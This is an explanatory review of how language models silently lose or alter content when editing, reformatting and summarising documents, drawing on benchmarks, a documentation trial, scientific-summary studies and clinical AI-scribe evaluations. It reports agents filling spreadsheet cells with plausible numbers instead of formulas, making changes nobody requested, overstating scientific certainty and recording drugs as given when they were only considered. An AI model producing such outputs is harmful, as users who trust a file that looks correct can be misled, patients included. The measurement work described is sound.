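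The last case is a one-page summary of the contract that leaves out where delivery drivers should park. This is a sensible cut if the summary is for the finance director, but the warehouse manager may need only that line. *HAD* (2025), which classifies hallucinations, counts missing details as an error only when the task requires a complete and accurate account of the source. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) likewise tells annotators that not every omission is an error, since a good translation often needs "not maximum but optimal accuracy".

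### A statement of what must survive

Comparing the source with the output reveals every difference between them, but not which differences are losses. Identifying the losses also requires knowing what the output had to keep, even if the user never wrote that down.

Archivists faced this problem long before language models, because they have to convert old files into formats that current software can open. *Data Without Meaning* (Knight and Pennock, 2009) describes "significant properties", the characteristics a file must keep to remain usable and understandable. Which properties are significant depends on the type of file and on who needs it. An email has to keep its recipient, which a report may not have. Legal records have strict requirements, while a funding body may need only the intellectual content. Keeping everything can be costly, infeasible or even undesirable, according to *Significance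 Is in the Eye of the Stakeholder*.

Translators reached a similar position. Lommel (2013) draws on the view, from manufacturing, that a product is good if it meets its stated requirements. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for classifying translation errors, defines an error as breaking a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications".

Such a statement can be short. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) used a list of six things to decide whether a reworded safety policy still meant the same:

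- the strength of "must", "should" and "may"
- the behaviours the policy covers
- its exceptions and what triggers them
- who has to justify an action
- the default decision in unclear cases
- how severe a risk must be before an action counts as unsafe

A rewording passed only if all three annotators judged that it preserved all six. For the payment table, it would have been enough to say in one sentence that every amount, due date and interest rule must be kept, along with any exceptions.

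A conversion can often manage without a written list of what to keep, because the obvious default is to keep everything. A summary has no such default, so it needs the list. Without one, the manufacturer can complain that the summary left out the exception, someone else can reply that it was a detail, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method for detecting omissions in summaries tests whether a summary covers a particular fact, so it too needs someone to choose the fact first.

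A user who has not read a contract can still list what its summary should include, by naming kinds of content. The manufacturer, for example, can ask for every deadline, every sum and every exception to either. Such a list will not cover surprises, such as a clause that lets the supplier transfer the contract to a competitor. For those, the user still depends on the model's judgment of what is important.

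Even detailed rules leave some disagreement. Liu and colleagues wrote 27 rules for converted conversations, and their checker flagged 28 apparent defects as avoidable losses. Human reviewers confirmed 23, judged one a harmless change of form and could not settle the other four.

Even if every item on a list survives, other parts of the document may be lost. According to a definition from digital archiving posted by Leipzig University, the survival of such properties is "necessary but not sufficient" to verify that an irreversible conversion preserved the content. For example, a summary of the supply contract could keep every deadline, sum and exception but leave out who owns the moulds.

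## Losses in editing and reformatting

The most detailed evidence on losses in editing comes from DELEGATE-52, the benchmark of reversible edits that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026. It tests what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly and nobody checks it between edits.

### Measuring loss with a round trip

A round trip is an edit followed by its inverse, such as splitting the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, by expense category and then merging the files. The model merges the files in a new session, with no record of the split. The result is checked against the original ledger, so nobody has to prepare a correct set of split files, which would be a lot of work for a benchmark with 2,125 edits.

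Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of a recipe's score, and tips count for 20%. In a simplified example, a recipe with ten ingredients and two tips comes back with all its steps but without one ingredient and one tip. Its score would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, or 86%.

Each round trip should return the document to its original state, so the researchers could run several in a row. The main test has ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each round trip starts from the previous one's output, including any damage, and the score always compares the current version with the original. A score of 75% after 20 edits therefore means that about a quarter of the original content is missing or wrong.

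The researchers built 310 of these test environments, about six for each of 52 fields, which include crystallography, music notation and film subtitles. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten possible edits, and related files that the model doesn't need. The ledger, for instance, comes with the organisation's reimbursement policy. Other edits to the ledger include converting its amounts to euros and rewriting it in the format of a different accounting program. An edit can't just add a new section, because the model could reverse that by deleting the section.

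A model that ignored both instructions and returned the file untouched would score 100%. To check whether this was happening, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps from both good and bad round trips. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% they had attempted only part, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. A round trip also can't show which of its two edits did the damage. The method measures how much content survives editing, but it is a poor measure of edit quality because a clumsy edit that happens to reverse cleanly still scores well.

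### Scores after 20 edits

All 19 models damaged the documents, and on average they lost half of the content by the end. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of runs in which the document lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
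| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The scores people quote are measured after 20 edits, and they greatly overstate the risk to someone who asks for one change and then reads the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2% of the content in its first round trip, which consisted of two demanding edits.

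A model's score after the first round trip is also a poor guide to its score after the tenth. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. A short trial of two models could easily fail to show a difference like that.

Results varied a lot between fields. Laban's team called a model "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Seventeen of the 19 models were ready for Python, a programming language. In every other field, most models fell short, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. In about 80% of combinations of model and field, the documents lost at least a fifth of their content.

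Some of this variation is related to the type of document and the type of edit. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, the researchers found that repetitive, heavily structured documents survived better than ordinary prose. Science and engineering files kept 97.3% of their content, while everyday documents kept 89.9%. Splitting, merging and sorting content into categories did more damage than local text changes. Edits that needed one kind of operation averaged 94.0%, while those that needed five averaged 82.6%. But the individual correlations were very weak and came from one model, so although they suggest that a contract is riskier than a parts list, they can't predict what will happen to any particular contract.

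Longer documents fared worse. The researchers made several versions of each of five documents, from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens long, and had GPT 5.4 edit them. After two edits, the shortest versions kept 97.3% and the longest 90.1%. After 20 edits, they kept 91.4% and 59.9%, so the gap grew from 7 points to more than 30. With only five documents the figures are noisy, and the 6,000-token versions did best after two edits. All five documents were lists of entries, chosen because they are easy to shorten, so the results might differ for a contract.

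The unneeded files did harm too. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but from 71.5% to 77.8% after 20 edits. Giving a model only the file it needs is a simple precaution.

With the basic harness described earlier, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and the older GPT 4.1's fell from 49.5% to 40.4%. Tools let a model leave irrelevant files unopened, but using them also meant processing two to five times as much input, and long inputs make models less accurate.

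Pictures fared much worse than text. In a small test with six photographs, the researchers asked nine image models to make changes such as autumn leaves and then undo them. The best model's images scored about 30% for similarity to the originals after 20 edits.

### Sudden losses and slowing damage

About 80% of the damage to documents comes from a few bad round trips, although the averages make it look gradual. Laban and colleagues call these critical failures, defined as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. In other round trips, the same models returned the documents almost or entirely intact. Stronger models had fewer critical failures, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors. Several clean results in a row are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

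The averages also fall more slowly than compounding would predict. If a model keeps the same fraction *r* of a document in every round trip, it keeps *r*ⁿ after *n* round trips. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after the first, and 0.943¹⁰ is about 0.56, so the formula predicts 56% after ten, but it kept 71.5%. It lost 5.7 percentage points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the tenth. For GPT 4o, the formula predicts that less than 0.1% would be left, but 14.7% was.

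Part of the explanation is that the edits repeat, and repeated edits do less harm. Each document has about seven edits on average, so many of the later round trips use one that the document has already been through. In a separate test on one document per field, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content after ten round trips with the same edit, and 66.9% when the edits varied. This makes sense if an edit tends to cause the same kind of loss each time. For example, if a conversion strips the comments from a ledger the first time, later round trips have no comments left to remove.

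Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. There are at least five edits to choose from, so none repeats in the first five round trips. After those five, GPT 5.4 still had 79.4% of the content left, more than the predicted level of about 75%.

Another likely reason is that the average mixes documents that lose content easily with documents that don't. Suppose two-thirds of the documents never lose anything and the other third lose 17.1% of their remaining content in every round trip. The average is 94.3% after one round trip, the same as GPT 5.4's, and about 72% after ten, very close to the real result. The real documents don't divide so neatly, since more than half of GPT 5.4's runs included a critical failure. Still, the example shows that the average can fall more and more slowly even when the affected documents lose content at a constant rate.

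Documents' scores also recover slightly. The separate drops in GPT 5.4's runs add up to 32.7 points on average, but the scores ended only 28.5 points down, so the documents must have regained about four points. Perhaps a later edit sometimes repaired a formatting error that had stopped the scoring software from reading part of the file.

When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7% and the model was still losing content, even though it was repeating the same few edits. They suspect that losses in the main test would have been larger with ten or more different edits per document, and a working document may well go through that many.

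### Missing content and wrong content

In 38 of the fields, Laban's team could count the parts of a document before and after editing, which let them separate deletion from corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong. If a ledger starts with 40 entries, ends with 36 and scores 70%, the four missing entries are 10% of the total, so deletion accounts for 10 of the 30 lost points and corruption for the other 20.

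Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage in the two weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Counting entries can understate deletion, because when a model drops one entry and invents another, the total stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. But a second analysis, based on labelled failures, found a smaller gap in the same direction. Deletions made up 43% of these failures for GPT 4o and 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

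Better models lose less of a document's content, but they replace a larger share of what they lose with something wrong. The file then keeps its length, so a checker can't use the usual clue, a shorter file, to spot the loss. For example, counting a contract's clauses won't reveal that its interest rate has changed from 6% to 8%.

### How far the results carry over

The paper attracted a lot of attention, and some of its authors responded with Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, but less than 1% for Python, and gives reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously.

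The first objection is that the benchmark is a stress test. Few people would let a model edit a contract 20 times without looking at it, and a person who checked after each step might catch a critical failure before the next edit built on it. This objection is weaker for automated systems, where one model's output goes straight to the next step.

The harness was also simple. Microsoft says commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, tools made for a particular field and human oversight. This is plausible, but Microsoft's note gives no data on how much these safeguards help, so it isn't evidence that any particular product is safe.

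The researchers did not measure whether the edits achieved their purpose or whether users were satisfied. A report that lost 5% of its content might still do its job, but a contract that lost 1% might be worthless if the missing text was the limit on liability.

Other features of the test probably make the models look better than they would in ordinary use. The documents are short, the instructions are precise and the edits repeat. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these models lost content and that some lost much more than others, but it doesn't show how often a commercial product will damage a given user's file.

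### Office files and the choice of harness

DELEGATE-52 uses plain text, which a model can write out again in full. A Word or Excel file is a package of linked parts that holds styles, formulas and references as well as words, so an agent has to edit it through software. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, ranging from a single edit to producing one document from several others. A program checks each finished file to confirm that the requested change is there and that specified other content, such as an untouched worksheet, has survived. A human reviewer agreed with the program on 122 of 128 sampled verdicts.

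The same model's pass rate depended heavily on its harness. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks (29) with a harness that offered a fixed set of document commands and no way to run code. It passed 52.4% with one that let it work through a command line. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it passed 64.8%, or 67.1% (141 tasks) when it also had written guidance on handling each type of file. Most of the improvement seems to come from being able to write and run programs, since the written guidance added little.

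DELEGATE-52 made a different comparison. The models in that benchmark could do the whole job by writing text, and giving them optional tools made the results slightly worse. With office files, every agent needs tools of some kind, and the comparison is between flexible and restrictive ones.

A strong model may also be able to work around a missing tool. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, passed almost the same number of 45 hard tasks without either its file-editing tools or its command line. In each case, it could still edit files with the one that remained. The restrictive harness in the office tests offered no such alternative.

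Jiang and colleagues found that results got much worse as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5, averaged over the harnesses it was tested in, passed 72.5% of single edits but 23.7% of tasks that drew on several documents. Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats on single edits and the lowest on long jobs within one document, where the tested systems passed 5.8% on average. A workbook's formulas depend on other cells, so a small mistake in one cell can spread to others.

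The most common failure was a file that looked right but did not work properly. In some spreadsheets, the agent had typed plausible numbers into cells that should have held formulas. If the manufacturer's price list had this fault, every total could be correct at first but wrong as soon as someone changed a price. Agents also damaged formulas, heading levels and tables while making unrelated changes.

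Some tasks fail for reasons other than silent content loss, such as missing files, timeouts and requested edits that the agent never made. The test documents are also small and artificial. The pass rates are a better measure of whether an agent can finish an office job than of how much content it loses.

### Changes outside the requested edit

People who ask for one change to a document usually assume that the rest will stay the same. Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *WordInferBench*, using real Word documents from the web. They reset the formatting of one object in each document, such as a table or a header, and asked an agent to restore it. The instruction either listed every change, pointed to a similar object to match, or left the agent to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document. They scored the edit and separately checked whether the other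 objects had stayed the same.

| Agent | Edit fully correct | No change found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code with GLM 5.2 | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 55.7% |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 31.5% | 85.1% |
| People using Word | 42.5% | Not reported |

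Even the best agent failed the second check on about one task in ten, and Codex with GPT-5.5 failed it on more than one in three. Typical problems were altered text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and changes to the document's structure. These rates are out of all the tasks, so some failures may have been files that would not open, which a user would notice at once.

The way an agent edits a file can itself cause damage. A Word document is a compressed folder of code files, and some agents unpacked it, changed the code directly and repacked it. The change could look correct in the code but break a reference elsewhere in the package. Word then either failed to open the file or discarded the change without warning.

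People also miss details when they edit documents. Nine paid annotators did the same tasks in Word with no time limit, and they got every detail right less often than the best agent. They set about as many individual attributes correctly (76.9% against the agent's 76.4%), but they tended to overlook one, and a single omission fails the task. The comparison would be more informative if it showed how often the annotators damaged the rest of the document. The annotators were also crowd workers editing someone else's files, and a lawyer editing a client's contract would probably take more care.

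Looking at the page is an unreliable way to find formatting changes. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of both versions of each document and a checklist of 81 attributes, and it found only 35% of the formatting differences. It mostly caught changes in colour and bold type, and missed changes in spacing and font.

Newer models do better on individual Word commands. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same authors, covers 231 of these commands with 642 tasks, such as merging cells or changing how footnotes are numbered. Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the tasks, while three human participants averaged 82.8%. The next-best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6, passed 66.7%. On the 96 tasks that combined several edits, Claude passed 84.4% and the human participants 69.4%.

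Claude Opus 5 failed 83 tasks. In 24 of them it delivered no document, a failure any user would notice. The other 59 documents opened normally but contained a mistake, most often a wrong setting or a faulty structure. Only five of the 59 had a change to the wrong thing or one that nobody had requested.

That is a low rate of damage elsewhere in the document, but Park and colleagues built each file to contain only what the edit needed, so there was little else to damage. They also checked only selected properties of the rest. The result shows that a recent model can carry out most Word commands correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the model would leave the other eight pages of a contract unchanged.

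An edit can also spoil a document by failing to update related text, as when a schedule keeps the old notice period. In *LEDGER*, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six models, the newest being GPT-5.2, on about 1,900 edits. Many of these edits, such as changing a caption that other paragraphs discuss, require changes elsewhere in the document. With the whole document in the context window, the models averaged 56% for consistency.

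The researchers then used software to map how parts of a document refer to or depend on each other. For each edit, the model received only the passage to be changed and the parts linked to it, and the software checked references and terms afterwards. Consistency rose to 76%. The improvement suggests that a model can receive the whole contract and still miss the schedule. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the model given the whole document changed only the targeted section and had no chance to correct the others.

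### A trial on real documentation

Benchmarks give precise numbers, but for artificial tasks. Ubuntu Server Gazette's *AI-bots shall eat my docs…*, which is undated, describes a real one. Its author is a technical writer who maintains the documentation for the server edition of the Ubuntu operating system. The writer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to convert a set of web pages from one markup language (the code that marks headings, links and so on) to another.

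About 95% of the results were correct. But the model removed all the tags marking button and menu names instead of converting them. On 2 of the 53 pages, the text no longer matched the published version, and the author never found out why. The missing tags were a consistent error, so a reviewer who found one would know to look for the rest. The two altered pages were a worse problem because checking the other 51 would not have revealed them.

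Other tasks in the trial also went wrong. While changing British spellings to American ones, Claude corrected some quotation marks without being asked. Gemini 3 Pro changed some American spellings to British. The author also wanted to clean up a list of 1,127 words for the spellchecker to ignore. GPT 4o cut the list to 29 words, and the spellchecker then reported 1,347 errors. The author's own review found 843 entries to remove, which would have left 284.

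The trial also had successes. Claude wrote short descriptions for almost 250 pages, which the author estimates saved the team one or two weeks. But for every task that saved time at the start, reviewing the result took two or three times as long as reviewing a colleague's work. This is one person's experience with models from 2025 or earlier, mostly with a single attempt at each task, so the error rates mean little. The extra review time is harder to dismiss, because if 2 pages in 53 are wrong and nobody knows which, someone has to read all 53.

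### Newer models

Scores on DELEGATE-52 improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, and GPT 4.1 kept 49.5% in April 2025. GPT 5 was no better that August, at 48.3%, but GPT 5.1 reached 60.5% in November, GPT 5.2 66.1% in December, and GPT 5.4 71.5% in March 2026. About 60% of this 16-month gain came in the first five months.

No one seems to have published scores on this benchmark for models released since then, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) is the nearest substitute, but it tests a different skill, editing programs that produce three-dimensional objects. Average scores on it rose from 40.1 for GPT-5.4 to 67.6 for GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, and from 34.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.6 for Claude Opus 5.5.

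Current models would therefore probably lose less than a quarter of a document over 20 edits, but how much less is unknown. Program code is a poor basis for an estimate, because Python was the only field in which most of the older models already lost almost nothing.

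## Losses in summaries

A round trip can't test a summary, so evaluators first have to decide what the summary should have kept. They have several ways of doing this, and any of them can miss a serious omission.

### Measuring omission when some is intended

The most direct way to measure what a summary loses is to have an expert list the facts it must contain and count how many it includes. If a lawyer lists ten facts from a supply contract and the summary includes nine, its coverage score is 90%, whether the missing fact is the delivery address or the limit on liability. Weighting the facts by importance would help, but someone has to choose the weights.

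The score also depends on how the lawyer divides up the facts. If "late sums bear 6% interest, except disputed ones" is a single item, a marker may tick it off when the summary includes only the first half. Listing the exception as a separate item means the score will reflect its loss. Item-by-item scoring works best for records with a fixed form, which provides an obvious checklist that few contracts or board papers have. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* applied it to simulated medication histories, where every entry needs a drug, a strength and a dose. Of 2,160 data points, the system got 36 wrong and left out 10.

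Another method is to see whether someone with only the summary can answer questions that the source answers. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, experts scored people's symptoms using only model-written reports, and their severity scores correlated at 0.86 with the researchers' own. This is a good test of whether a summary is adequate for a particular decision, but it detects an omission only if a question depends on the missing content. "What interest runs on late sums?" gets the answer "6%" whether or not the summary includes the exception for disputed sums. "Does interest run on disputed sums?" would reveal the omission, but whoever writes that question must already know about the exception.

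An evaluator can also ask general questions about the summary. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions about whether a summary overstates a conclusion by dropping words such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it turns a hypothesis into a fact. These questions suit almost any document, but they won't reveal a missing clause that had no hedge in it.

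Severity ratings record how much harm an omission could do, which a plain coverage score doesn't measure. But raters use their own judgment, and they can only rate the omissions they notice.

### Science summaries that overgeneralise

The best-known evidence on lost qualifiers comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, which came in equal numbers from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and four broader journals, including *Nature*. The other 600 covered 100 full-length reports of clinical studies. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers added six newer ones in March 2025.

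Two experts coded each text for whether it contained a "generalised" conclusion. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 out of 1.

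One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison, and added a safety claim that was not in the original conclusion.

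The researchers tried a plain request for a summary and one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table gives the number of texts with a generalised conclusion among 100 medical abstracts and among their summaries. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not try.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
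| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a warning about inaccuracies may cause them, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. A third prompt, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

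Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Between the oldest and newest versions, the number of generalised summaries rose from 51 to 89 for LLaMA and from 19 to 40 for Claude. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 34 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. The researchers recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is a weak basis for choosing a model, because ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 generalised summaries, did differ significantly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40, did not.

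For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by medical experts for other experts. The experts' summaries contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were 4.85 times as high as for the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but that treats odds as frequencies. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries had one, a little over twice the experts' rate.

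The coding is also strict. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as a generalisation, although many people report science that way and few readers would be misled. Added recommendations are more worrying but were rare. Among GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries, 51 introduced a claim about a whole category, 41 moved a result into the present tense and 5 added a recommendation. The researchers also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Still, the changes overwhelmingly made conclusions broader. With the plain request, 48 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries broadened a conclusion and 3 narrowed one.

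### Certainty in 2026 models

All ten of those models are now old. The closest study to a repeat with 2026 models is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether a rewritten claim sounds more or less certain than the original. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was given each pair of texts without labels and in both orders. Its verdicts tracked the average opinion of 129 human raters better than a typical individual rater's did, though the raters often disagreed with one another.

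In one study, models rewrote 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if reporting them in *The New York Times*. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of them, GPT-5.4 46.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.5%. The rewrites often used phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which present a finding as certain even if the original said "may". Human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, but the comparison is rough because those writers had other goals and more context.

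The direction of the error now varies between models. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 31.7% of the findings and lowered it for 24.0%, while GPT-5.4 raised it for 15.1% and lowered it for 31.0%. Understating a finding's certainty also distorts it, though in a medical report this is probably less dangerous than overstating it.

In a second experiment, which was closer to summarising, Belem and colleagues had five smaller models process 500 whole abstracts in several ways, including summarising them for a literature review. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. With 800 radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed. These figures are provisional, because the researchers did not validate the whole-document scoring against human judgments. The method also doesn't count claims that the models dropped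 completely.

The two studies reached conflicting results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion at zero. Claude did best in the earlier study, but in the later one Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the two worst models at rewriting findings as news, and it changed the certainty of 74.8% of them.

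Instructions did help in the later study, though they did not eliminate distortion. After the researchers told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty, the average share of rewrites in the news task that changed how certain a claim sounded fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction to preserve certainty removed most of the tilt towards overstatement. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or naming what to preserve may work better than a general warning against inaccuracy.

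Repeated paraphrasing can make these losses worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% came out more certain after one pass and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first pass.

Some overstatement in summaries comes from the text the model receives. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on papers from a few journals. In some fields, the model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. A research tool that can't get past a paywall may therefore overstate a finding even if it summarises the abstract faithfully.

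### Clinical notes

Medicine has some of the most detailed counts, partly because hospitals now use "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a trial of one such scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

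Omissions were the most common error, affecting 64 notes (18%). Fabrications affected 41 (11.5%). In another 33 notes (9.3%), something from the conversation was recorded inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person.

| Severity | Notes with an omission | Notes with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 (serious and imminent risk) | 3 | 3 |

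The fabrications were more serious on average. About 22% of them scored 4 or 5, compared with 11% of the omissions. But the omission of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed also received the top score. The scribe also dropped the conditions from an instruction to continue a medicine, reducing it to "take for one month", which the doctor rated 2. Overall, 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error of some kind that the doctors considered serious.

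The omission rate could be too low or too high. The doctors assessed their own visits, typically about four hours later, and could not report omissions of details they had forgotten. They also counted as an omission anything missing that they would have put in the note, including points another doctor would leave out.

Other studies use different denominators, so their rates are hard to compare. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences annotated by clinicians and found a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the fabrications could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If the 1.47% rate applied independently to each sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one fabrication. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical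 summaries, cites fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different units and definitions probably account for some of that range.

Fabrications sometimes outnumber omissions. Of the psychosis-risk reports, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote, 2.7% contained a fabrication that affected the scoring, while 1.8% had a minor or moderate omission. None left out a safety concern. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, recorded 19 fabrications or similar errors, 10 of them major, and one major omission.

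Length partly explains the balance between omissions and wrong content. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer notes had fewer omissions but more wrong content. Omissions were the bigger problem in that study, so the longer notes were more accurate overall, though they take longer to check.

*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined 31 summaries of calls about heart attack patients. Several times, a doctor had said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given. Raters described omissions more often than errors like this one, but this small change is more alarming because the receiving doctor can ask for a missing test result but has no reason to ask about a drug recorded as given.

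### News and quotations

The evidence on news summaries is thinner than public concern would suggest. Peters and Chin-Yee cite 2025 BBC research that found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries by OpenAI's models, 17% by Perplexity, 27% by Microsoft's Copilot and 34% by Gemini. The single percentage for each assistant doesn't separate altered quotations, wrong facts and missing context.

*Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) tested small language models on Norwegian news articles. It reports that some summaries contained invented quotes, and some repeated the start of an article and missed important information further down. Volunteers preferred the human-written summary in 138 comparisons and the model's in 8. The models were far weaker than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the study doesn't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would alter a quotation today. Someone could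 measure this fairly easily, because ordinary software can search an article for the exact words between quotation marks.

### Dissent and late exceptions

Summaries may also lose some kinds of content more often than others. In *The Summary Drops the Dissent*, Safahi (2026) argues that meeting summaries keep what many people said and cut an objection that one person raised once. If the decision later goes wrong, the record suggests that nobody foresaw the problem. The argument is plausible, and Safahi has attended meetings for forty years, but the essay is an opinion piece with no measurements. Safahi also concedes that human note-takers have the same tendency, and that a model is usually good at naming the objectors when asked.

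The forum post *how summarization loses safety signal depends on the model* describes a more controlled comparison. A model left an important fact out of its summary when given a neutral instruction, but kept it in a summary of the same length when told to watch for risks. The fact would have fit in the first summary, so the wording of the request determined whether the model included it.

Summaries can also leave out minor figures. *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online lesson, describes an informal 2026 test in which ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised a historical text. Every summary omitted the only woman who takes an active part in it. The lesson also cites FABLES, a 2024 study of summaries of books, where between a third and two-thirds of them left out key events.

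Contracts often put exceptions near the end, in a schedule or a list of definitions, so it matters whether models neglect the later parts of a source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries matched the beginning of the source slightly better than the end. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, they averaged 0.828 to 0.860 against the first part and 0.820 to 0.840 against the last. This is weak evidence about exceptions, because the gap is small and a summary could lose a ten-word exception with almost no effect on its score.

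A direct test would put the same exception near the start of some copies of a contract and near the end of others, then count how often it appeared in the summaries. The same design would work for dissent. One speaker would raise an objection once in some versions of a meeting transcript, and several speakers would repeat it in others.

### Reporting what a summary leaves out

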